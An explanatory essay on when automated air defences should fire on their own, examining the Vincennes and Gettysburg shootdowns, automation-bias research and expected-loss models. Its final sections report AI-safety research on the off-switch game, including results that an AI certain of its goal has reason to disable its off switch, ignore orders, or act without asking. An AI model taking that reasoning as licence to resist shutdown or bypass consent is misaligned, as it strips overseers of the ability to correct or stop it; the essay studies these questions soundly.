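Harmless errors can also go unrecorded. The Navy's daily log for that week, an admittedly incomplete record, includes Gloucester's interception but not Jarrett's burst, and Cox's history of the month also omits the burst. The Pentagon did describe it in a report on soldiers' and sailors' possible exposure to depleted uranium, a metal used in some Phalanx ammunition. The incident might have left even less of a public record if the gun had been known to fire ordinary steel.

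An accident rate can't be calculated without counting the hours when nothing went wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 ships each ran their guns in automatic for six hours a day over 40 days. One stray burst would then be a rate of one per 4,800 hours. If the same ships used automatic mode only during alarms, for a total of 50 hours, the rate would be one per 50 hours. Hours are a crude measure, because an hour with nothing near the ship hardly tests the gun. A better measure would be the number of friendly aircraft, chaff clouds and pieces of debris that came within range while the gun was free to fire.

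Stark is one of the few cases with a partial count of the days when nothing happened. If one in about 330 Iraqi missions led to an attack that killed 37 Americans, the average was 0.11 deaths per mission. Suppose that putting the gun in automatic when a Mirage turned towards the ship would have given an even chance of saving all 37. Automatic mode would then have saved an average of about 0.056 lives per mission, and would have done more harm than good only if it had killed a passing pilot more often than once in 18 missions.

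That estimate makes automatic mode look better than it should, because it uses a period that ended with the attack. A single attack is also consistent with a true frequency as low as one in 13,000 missions. At that frequency, the gun would have done more harm than good if it killed more than one pilot per about 700 missions.

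## Does a human decision to fire prevent mistaken engagements?

Requiring a person to approve each shot does not always prevent mistaken engagements. Patriots and close-in guns have hit the wrong targets in automatic mode, but USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024 also fired at the wrong aircraft, and in both cases people made the decision. A person can prevent a mistake only by having information the computer lacks or by interpreting the same information better. On Vincennes, the computer had the better information, and the crew did not use it. On Gettysburg, faulty equipment had removed much of the evidence, and the people on watch did not know it was missing.

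### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airliner was 27 minutes late, and military aircraft used the same airport. The cruiser's captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key himself, and about seven minutes after takeoff two missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

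Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had unusually good evidence, because the ship's computers had recorded the position, height, speed and IFF replies of every track. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the recordings contradict much of what made the aircraft look like an attacker to the crew:

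| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Only Mode 3, code 6760 | Also Mode 2, code 1100, which Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Height | Rising steadily, to about 13,000 feet (4 km) at launch | Falling, to 7,000 or 8,000 feet at launch |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |

The middle column shows a steady climb along a civil airway, with only a civil code, as would be normal for an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas. This does not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, since military aircraft can also answer in Mode 3.

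The crew's belief that the aircraft was a fighter began with a single IFF reply in Mode 2, an old military mode without encryption. The sailor supervising identification selected the new track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airport because he had to move it by hand. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The reply appeared at most a few times on operators' separate IFF readouts, and Aegis never attached it to the track. But the sailor announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit, and a colleague put that label on the large display.

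Some of the crew had doubts. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that a sailor looked for a flight in the published timetable and concluded that none was scheduled. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. An officer then told Rogers that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

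Rogers was also more patient than the outcome suggests. He had told his superior that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles (37 km) away unless it turned back. He held fire at that distance because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might send out. He waited more than a minute longer for better evidence, but the evidence he received was worse.

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The sailor who passed track data around the room then began reporting that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The sailor's console showed the aircraft climbing, as did the console of the officer advising Rogers on air threats. That officer passed on the reports without looking at his console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior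 officers watched could not show altitude as it changed.

### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty had no certain explanation for the false reports, so he consulted Navy medical officers who had studied combat stress. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who already believes in an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas a week earlier, intelligence had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off desks.

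Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the sailor may have called out only distances, which were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for heights, or that he may have confused the two numbers on his own screen. Cox gives a third explanation, involving track numbers. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, but the computer then adopted the number 4131 from another ship, and 4474 passed to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

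Cox's account does not contradict Fogarty's finding that no mix-up of tracks occurred on the data link. Fogarty meant that the link had never given one number to two aircraft at the same time, and a person can ask about an old number even when the link is working correctly. The recordings also fit Cox's account quite well. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. However, the match in speed does not explain why several people believed they had watched the airliner descend.

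The memories are poor evidence too. The supervisor of the ship's air controllers recalled a height of 7,800 feet at about the time of impact. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea. He had probably seen a real number and misremembered when he saw it. Three other people in the room supported the report of a descent, but it is not clear that they reached that view independently, since all of them had been listening to the same excited voice.

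### Whether the right height would have changed the decision

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on what the computer system showed, he "might not have engaged". The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed with each other. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information would have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

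Crowe may be right about what Rogers would have done, but that counts more against the default label than in favour of the shot. Under standing guidance, ships were to label every track that originated in Iran as an assumed enemy, so an airliner from Bandar Abbas began its flight under suspicion. Crist ordered a correction. Crowe thought Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". That rule suits a carrier group in open war better than it suited the Gulf, which more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed each week.

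The two missiles that hit Stark killed 37 people. If an attack on Vincennes would have killed as many, and the only innocent explanation for the track was an airliner with 290 people aboard, the engagement threshold is 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or 89%. Given what he had heard, Rogers may sincerely have believed he was that certain that the track was hostile, but a crew that had noticed the steady climb could hardly have been.

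The crew of Vincennes also gave too much weight to the aircraft's silence. The ship sent repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. Cox notes that nobody knows whether he heard any of them or realised they were meant for him. An airliner whose crew had not heard the warnings would have stayed on course just as an attacker would, so failing to turn away was weak evidence of hostile intent.

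Aegis would probably not have fired on the airliner if it had been operating automatically. The published report contains only one legible rule for automatically labelling aircraft as enemies. It applied to tracks above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and the airliner was far below both limits. No target triggered the ship's automatic alerts during the engagement. This is not certain, because the published version omits some of the settings, and a broader rule, like the one the Tornado matched in 2003, might have matched the airliner. Aegis also could not identify an aircraft's type, and nobody had claimed that it could. Crowe emphasised that people had to do that.

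The procedure for approving a shot did not make anyone recheck the evidence, either. In the last minute and a half, the officer responsible for releasing the weapons repeatedly pressed buttons that the system rejected, and it kept prompting him to select a weapon. The procedure required him only to operate the console correctly. It could easily have also required him to confirm the target's height, which was on the same console.

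Some of the crew of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, 18 nautical miles away, correctly identified the track as an airliner. One sailor judged it to be a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims, and a colleague recalled reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Sides' captain, David Carlson, also decided that it was an airliner, according to Cox, but did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture. Vincennes did have the better radar, but its crew still misidentified the aircraft.

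### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Thirty-six years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg had a much better version of Aegis than Vincennes, and its sensors shared far more data with other ships and aircraft. On the night of 21 December 2024, hours after American strikes on Yemen, the Houthis attacked the carrier group with drones and cruise missiles, earlier than Gettysburg's crew had expected.

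At about 23:25 GMT, Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier after refuelling other aircraft. The two airmen watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Within about a minute, the ship fired a second missile at another F/A-18F. That crew had seen the first explosion and considered ejecting, but the pilot accelerated and the missile passed 100 feet (30 m) behind them, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reported that Gettysburg had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

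The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Working IFF would probably have prevented this classification error, because a cruise missile doesn't send a friendly reply. Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently. Among other faults, it showed old replies and failed to match replies to tracks. Link 16, over which friendly aircraft report their positions, had also become unreliable and had been down for about three hours that evening. Near the time of the shots, a helicopter landing forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar plane had trouble with its radar.

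The crew might have allowed for faults they knew about, but the watch had just changed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. When the jets appeared as "unknown", the operators treated the label as if a working IFF check had failed to identify them as friendly.

The formula from earlier shows how much this matters. If a friendly fighter answers 95% of the time, silence is about 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a track being hostile are 1 to 50 before the challenge:

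| State of the ship's IFF | Silence from an enemy ÷ silence from a friend | Probability of hostile after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 20 | 29% |
| Failing half the time | 1.9 | 4% |
| Not working | 1 | 2% |

Under the 5% threshold calculated earlier for a two-person fighter, a crew should fire if it believes the IFF is working but not if it knows the IFF fails half the time, even though the radar picture is the same. The fault therefore did harm mainly because the crew did not know about it. A person who approves shots without knowing whether the equipment is working will repeat its errors and be too confident in them.

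### What the people around the captain could have done

Investigators did not accept that the faults excused the captain's decision to fire, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They wrote that people at several levels could have prevented it, and that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The group lacked what the Navy calls "forceful backup", in which people who see a commander making a mistake say so loudly enough to stop him.

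People who have hardly worked together find it difficult to back each other up. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. Gettysburg had no part in planning that day's strikes, and its watch team did not properly understand when the aircraft would leave and return. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a senior Navy officer blames the missed training for some of the failure to follow procedures and speak up.

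When somebody did notice the mistake, the warning had little effect. The strike group's lawyer saw that tracks identified as missiles had turned blue, the colour for friendly tracks, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire.

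An order after two or three minutes would have been too late for either jet, since both missiles had left within about a minute. It could still have protected the third aircraft and anyone else flying back to the carrier. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, but he would have had to learn of the first, realise what had happened and contact the ship within that minute. Oversight from another ship is useful when somebody is questioning the target before the first missile leaves, but after that it depends on luck.

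Accounts differ on how far the equipment was to blame. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, backup and cohesion, but neither IFF nor Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but also describes the IFF malfunction. The investigation passages that TWZ quotes are more convincing because they list the "deficient condition" of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown.

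The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident, which also suggests that it took the equipment problems seriously. It started 15 training initiatives as well. One officer told TWZ that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, and that the Navy and its contractors had worked to fix the software. If other ships had the same fault, their crews were also approving or refusing shots on evidence that was worse than they thought. Better software will help with that fault, but crews coming on watch still need to be told when something breaks.

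### Hessen and the aircraft over Kuwait

In February 2024, ten months before Gettysburg's mistake, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a drone over the Red Sea that turned out to be American. The German defence ministry said that the crew had tried to identify the drone before firing and that nobody had recognised it as friendly. Both missiles missed, reportedly because of technical faults. The crew did roughly what critics of automatic weapons would want by checking with others before firing, but this helps only if the people consulted know about every friendly aircraft, including those that report to another command.

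The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is harder to learn from, because reports disagree about whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a ground battery shot them down. If it was a fighter, a pilot probably chose to fire, since fighters do not normally launch missiles by themselves. New Lines Magazine asked whether the American aircraft had failed to send an IFF signal or whether the defenders' crew or software had failed to recognise one. Whether better human judgement could have saved the aircraft depends largely on the answer, which neither CENTCOM's statement nor the press reports give.

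### Trusting an aid too much or too little

Accidents show how human approval can fail, but not how often. Experiments can count both errors and successes. Most give people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong and measure when they follow its advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a cause of over-reliance.

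In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had an aid that usually alerted them when something needed attention. These students came to rely on the aid, and when it missed an event they responded only 59% of the time, although their instruments showed the event correctly. Students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time.

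Adding a second operator at the same display may not make a firing decision much safer. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared pairs with people working alone and found that the pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. A second person with a different source of information, as Sides had in 1988, might still help.

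People also reject good advice. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma photographs of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated detector also gave an answer. The students trusted it at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector. Earlier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, with nearly 275 students, found that people tended to rely on themselves and were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one.

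Suppose a person identifies 80% of targets correctly, an aid identifies 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 26% of targets. Only the aid is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, and only the person is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the aid is right in more than two thirds of the disagreements. A person who always keeps their own answer gets 80% of targets right, while one who always accepts the aid's answer gets 90%. To do better than the aid, a person has to know when to overrule it, for example because they can see that the target is climbing.

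In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a much broader group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and participants' confidence in their own answers also affected how much they relied on the advice. A short course that gives operators only a little knowledge of a system could therefore increase over-reliance, although the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone.

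In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had participants decide whether to fire at people they had briefly seen marked as enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. The robot's advice contained no information, so every reversal was over-reliance. But participants could not look at the images again, which made their memory easy to doubt.

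Automation bias only partly describes the mistakes on Vincennes and Gettysburg. On Vincennes, people believed one stray reading and each other over the main computer's record, which is closer to under-reliance. Carlson, on Sides, relied too much on another ship's system. Gettysburg's watch relied too much on IFF and Link 16, and investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both were working. A general instruction to trust the system less might have helped on Gettysburg but could have made things worse on Vincennes.

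### When it helps to know how reliable an aid is

Telling people to trust a system more or less is much cruder than telling them how often it is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested disclosing a system's reliability in a simulated combat task with 24 participants. The aid worked like IFF for infantry. It could recognise a friend with a working transponder, but it labelled everyone else "unknown". Its reliability varied, and the half of the participants who were told the level adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others did.

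Wang and colleagues measured that readiness separately from the ability to tell friends from enemies. In signal detection theory, the usual method for this, H is the share of enemies a person fires at and A the share of friends. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(A)

response bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(A))

Sensitivity measures how well an operator tells enemies from friends, and a higher response bias means more reluctance to fire. Suppose an operator fires at 90% of enemies and 20% of friends. Sensitivity is 2.12 and response bias is −0.22. After a warning that "unknown" often means a friend, the operator fires at 80% of enemies and 10% of friends. Response bias has risen to +0.22 but sensitivity is still 2.12, so the operator has become more cautious without getting better at telling enemies from friends.

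Whether that is an improvement depends on the losses. For 100 enemies and 100 friends, with each missed enemy killing 40 people and every shot hitting:

| Friends at risk | Expected deaths before the warning | Expected deaths after it |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters, crew of two | 440 | 820 |
| Airliners, 200 people | 4,400 | 2,800 |

The same warning makes one situation much safer and the other much more dangerous. An operator therefore needs to know how reliable the aid is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

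A reliability figure can also become wrong when the mix of targets changes. Suppose the aid labels every enemy "unknown", along with a quarter of friends, whose transponders fail to answer. If half of the targets are enemies, 80% of the "unknowns" are enemies, and a trainer could reasonably call the label 80% reliable. If only one target in ten is an enemy, the figure drops to 31%, although the aid works as before. It is safer to tell operators how often friends fail to answer and, separately, how common enemies are that day.

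The design of the display also affects how well people use the aid. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) tested displays that showed the aid's answer and its reliability either together or in separate places. Participants in simulated combat relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together. Showing reliability with a random mesh instead of a pie chart also helped them tell targets apart. When other participants saw only brief still scenes, the mesh had this advantage only at lower levels of reliability. People who have only a second or two to look, such as a crew facing a fast missile, seem to gain less from a well-designed display.

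The Vincennes incident showed the need to display facts where people are already looking. Crowe recommended studying a way to mark tracks as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so that senior officers would not have to shift their attention between displays. On Gettysburg, the equivalent would have been a notice that the IFF was unreliable, shown beside each "unknown" label. The system would have had to detect its own fault, and some of Gettysburg's intermittent failures might have made that difficult.

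Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In the camouflage experiments, students who knew why the detector might err trusted and relied on it more, even when their trust was unwarranted. Knowing the reason can make errors seem understandable and therefore harmless. Operators probably need both the reason and the error rate, so that they know when to look harder and how often they will need to.

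### From students to ships' crews

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and none of them could die from a mistake. They usually judged many targets in a short time, and the aid was wrong often enough that they learned not to expect it to be perfect. A Patriot or Aegis crew may work for months without seeing a false target in combat. In this respect, the experiments probably understate over-reliance, because people check less carefully for something they have never seen.

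Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They also concluded that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Rogers fits this description fairly well, since he was directing a gun battle while an adviser watched the air for him, although the error he received came from people rather than automation.

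Crews have advantages over participants in a laboratory. They can ask another ship, watch how a track develops and use what they know about the day's flights. Officers at one Patriot battery in 2003 spared the second F/A-18 by looking at its flight data. The experiments are better evidence of the direction of people's errors than of how often they will occur on a real ship. To measure how often, a navy would have to insert false targets and equipment faults into realistic exercises without warning the crew, and count how many shots they approve.

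## When should automatic fire wait for consent, and when only for a veto?

Waiting for an operator's approval makes sense if the friends it saves outnumber the attackers it lets through. A commander can compare the four settings once exercises have shown how often operators approve shots at attackers in time and how often they stop shots at friends.

Call a track that meets the weapon's firing criteria a flagged target, and let p be the probability that it is hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed attacker and a hit on a friend each cost 100, that every shot hits, and that the operator responds like this:

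| Flagged target | Approves in time | Stops the shot | Gives no answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Friend | 50% | 40% | 10% |

When the operator gives no answer, the weapon fires under veto but not under consent. The expected losses per flagged target are:

| Setting | p = 0.82 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 82 | 10 |
| Consent | 17.2 | 46 |
| Veto | 14.9 | 54.5 |
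| Automatic | 18 | 90 |

The first value of p is close to the American Patriot record in 2003, when by Hawley's count nine of 11 engagements were against real missiles. At that value, veto is the best setting by a small margin. At p = 0.10, this operator approves so many shots at friends that it is better to leave the weapon off. If the operator rejected 95% of shots at friends and still approved 90% of shots at attackers, the loss under consent would fall to 9.1 in the first case and 5.5 in the second, the lowest in each column.

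*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, uses the same kind of expected-value comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Applying it to weapon settings extends the method, but the inputs are the same: both error rates, the harm from each error and the prior probability.

### The consent condition

Let m be the share of attackers for which the operator does not approve fire in time, and r the share of friends for which the operator does not approve fire. As before, L is the loss from a missed attacker and F the loss from hitting a friend.

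Loss under automatic = (1 − p) × F

Loss under consent = p × m × L + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × F

Consent therefore has the lower loss when

(1 − p) × r × F > p × m × L

The left side is the harm to friends that the operator prevents, and the right side is the harm from attackers the operator lets through. Consent also has to be better than leaving the weapon off, which requires

p × (1 − m) × L > (1 − p) × (1 − r) × F

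Both conditions can hold at the same value of p only if r is greater than m. An operator who withholds consent equally often for friends and attackers adds nothing. The same conditions apply to a veto, with m and r as the shares of attackers and friends for which the operator vetoes firing.

Choosing between consent and veto therefore means deciding whether the weapon should fire when the operator doesn't answer, so the engagement threshold applies to the targets in those cases. In the example, the operator fails to answer for 10% of friends and 5% of attackers, perhaps because friends are more confusing. A missing answer halves the odds that the target is hostile, so veto is better than consent only if the odds before the operator failed to answer were above 2 × F ÷ L.

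The best setting then depends on p as follows, using the first operator and, for the last two columns, the earlier figure of 40 deaths from a missed attacker:

| Best setting | Equal losses | Friend is a fighter, crew of two | Friend is an airliner, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Below 36% | Below 3% | Below 74% |
| Consent | 36–67% | 3–9% | 74–91% |
| Veto | 67–89% | 9–29% | 91–98% |
| Automatic | Above 89% | Above 29% | Above 98% |

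When p is 82%, its 2003 value, automatic fire is better by a wide margin in the fighter column. With r at 50%, consent would have been better only if operators had failed to approve fire on fewer than about one attacker in 180. This counts against the view that the Army's main mistake was to let Patriot fire by itself. But 11 engagements are too few to estimate p reliably, and the calculation takes the firing criteria as given. The British inquiry wanted tighter criteria, which would have raised p by keeping aircraft like the Tornado from being flagged, without making anyone wait for approval.

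### The off-switch game

Researchers in AI safety have studied much the same choice from the machine's side. They worry that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines a robot that is designed to produce value for a person but is unsure how much value, U, an action would have. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

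Write E for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. This can never be less than E[U] or 0, and it is more than both whenever U might be positive or negative. The robot's own uncertainty gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. If it is certain about U, it gains nothing by waiting.

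Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game carries over fairly directly to weapons, though they did not write about them. Firing is worth +L if the target is an attacker and −F if it is a friend. If L and F are both 100 and the probability p that the target is an attacker is 0.82, firing at once is worth 64, staying off is worth 0, and waiting for a perfect operator is worth 82. With a Patriot battery, a commander decides beforehand whether it will wait, but the calculation is the same because the commander also wants the best outcome and doesn't know whose aircraft will appear.

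Waiting is valuable only because the person's answer is related to U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, stops the robot, waiting is worth a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which is never more than the better of the two. This is the earlier case where r equals m.

People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They modelled an error-prone person as allowing an action with probability

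1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U ÷ β))

where a larger β means more errors. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when the robot should still wait. If its belief about U follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ (2β)

With σ at 20 and β at 10, for example, the robot should wait if the expected value is between −20 and +20. Doubling β halves that range, and doubling σ quadruples it.

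The formula for human error suits weapons badly because it is based on the assumption that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The crew of the Vincennes made their mistake with 290 lives at stake. Operators go wrong when a friend looks like an attacker, and a large F doesn't make the two easier to tell apart. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the formula's assumption and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot believes and however the person errs. For a weapon, measuring m and r directly is simpler.

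### When the machine knows something the person does not

If people make mistakes, a machine might do better by sometimes ignoring them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that learns what a person values from the person's orders. With a correct model of the person, the robot eventually did better than one that always obeyed, and the gain was larger when the person made more errors. But when the model left out things the person cared about, the robot could do worse than an obedient one. The paper concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

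They also proposed a test in which the robot obeys every order for a while and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same. If its choices often differ from the orders, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. A battery could be tested the same way, by running it under consent and comparing its recommendations with its operators' decisions before anyone switches it to automatic. Frequent disagreement would be a good reason not to switch. Agreement would be weaker evidence in favour of switching, because operators tend to accept recommendations. They should therefore record their own judgement before seeing the computer's.

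In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption and found that acting without asking can be best even when the person never reasons badly. In their example, a person wants some files deleted and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. An assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. The payoffs from running the code are:

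| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, so asking about it is hardly worthwhile. The person also learns from a request that the code is new.

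Garber and colleagues also proved that a side that knows everything the other knows can decide alone without loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can reduce how often the machine should ask. The number of shots that need approval is therefore a poor measure of how well people control a weapon.

An air defence usually falls between the extremes. Its computer has precise measurements of the track, and its operators may know which friendly flights are due. There is often too little time to share all this information, so it makes sense to ask the operators about tracks where their knowledge could change the answer. On Gettysburg, the operators wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so asking them about a returning jet was of little use.

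### What waiting costs

Garber and colleagues assume, as in the original game, that asking carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety research, drops this assumption. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if messages carry any penalty, however small, a robot that is certain what the person wants will always disable the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational.

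The main drawback of asking for consent to fire is the delay. The term m already covers attackers not approved in time, but even a timely approval may leave time for only one shot instead of two. Suppose, as before, that one shot stops an attacker 70% of the time and two stop it 91% of the time. With L at 100, the expected loss per attacker is 9 under automatic fire. Under consent, it is 30 if the operator approves and 100 if not, which averages 37 with a 90% approval rate. At p = 0.82, waiting therefore adds 0.82 × 28, or about 23, to the expected loss from attackers and reduces the expected loss from firing on friends by only 9. The earlier result, in which consent was slightly better than automatic fire, holds only if approval leaves time for both shots.

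The Alignment Forum post also considers a robot with many tasks ahead of it and a person who can say only "go ahead" or "shut down". Shutting down over one bad proposal loses all the later good ones. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this in the post's example. An operator has a similar problem if the only way to spare one aircraft is to disable every launcher during an attack. A button that rejects a single target lets the operator spare a friendly aircraft while keeping the launchers available against other targets, and operators will probably use it sooner.

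Another objection is that the off switch should not depend on the machine's beliefs at all. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Carey's reply to the off-switch game, argues for shutdown that works under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. This is more persuasive for weapons than for household robots, because a fault that makes a computer misclassify an aircraft might also affect how it handles a veto, while a simple circuit that cuts power to the launcher would still work.

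### Changing the setting during operations

The best setting depends on p, F and the time available, so it can differ between targets that one battery detects within the same minute. Suppose 60% of flagged targets have a clear ballistic trajectory and are 98% likely to be hostile, while the rest are ambiguous and 50% likely to be hostile. With the first operator and equal losses, the best single setting is veto, with an expected loss of 16.7 per target. Firing automatically at the clear targets and asking for consent on the ambiguous ones reduces the expected loss to 13.2.

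The right setting can also vary by sector. A corridor that friendly aircraft use to fly home has a lower p than the open sea on the ship's other side, so it may be right to require consent in the corridor and allow automatic fire toward the sea. Patriot made such distinctions difficult. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence an engagement.

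The choice also depends on the number of attackers. If an operator needs ten seconds for each decision and 20 targets arrive in a minute, the operator has time to decide on only six. If firing requires consent, the defence fires at none of the other 14. Hawley, who is otherwise sceptical of automatic operation, accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles requires it. He warns that operators who supervise too closely can also hold the system back when action is needed.

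Alert levels can determine who gives consent. Suppose a distant headquarters with a full picture of air traffic rejects 95% of friends but approves only 60% of attackers in time. At p = 0.10, requiring its approval gives an expected loss of 8.5, lower than any setting with the first operator. At p = 0.82, the loss is 33.7, about twice that of letting the battery fire by itself. The Air Force's 2003 decision to take away the batteries' authority to fire was therefore reasonable if it expected few further missiles, but it would have led to serious losses in a heavy attack.

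Neighbouring batteries also affect each other's best setting. Agrawal and colleagues showed that two machines that would each wait for approval when alone may not wait when together. In their example, two programs run competing advertising campaigns, and each estimates that its own will do well and the other's will lose money. If one waits, the manager might approve only the other's campaign, so both launch without asking. Batteries under separate commanders could end up on automatic fire for a similar reason, if each commander distrusts the other's crew.

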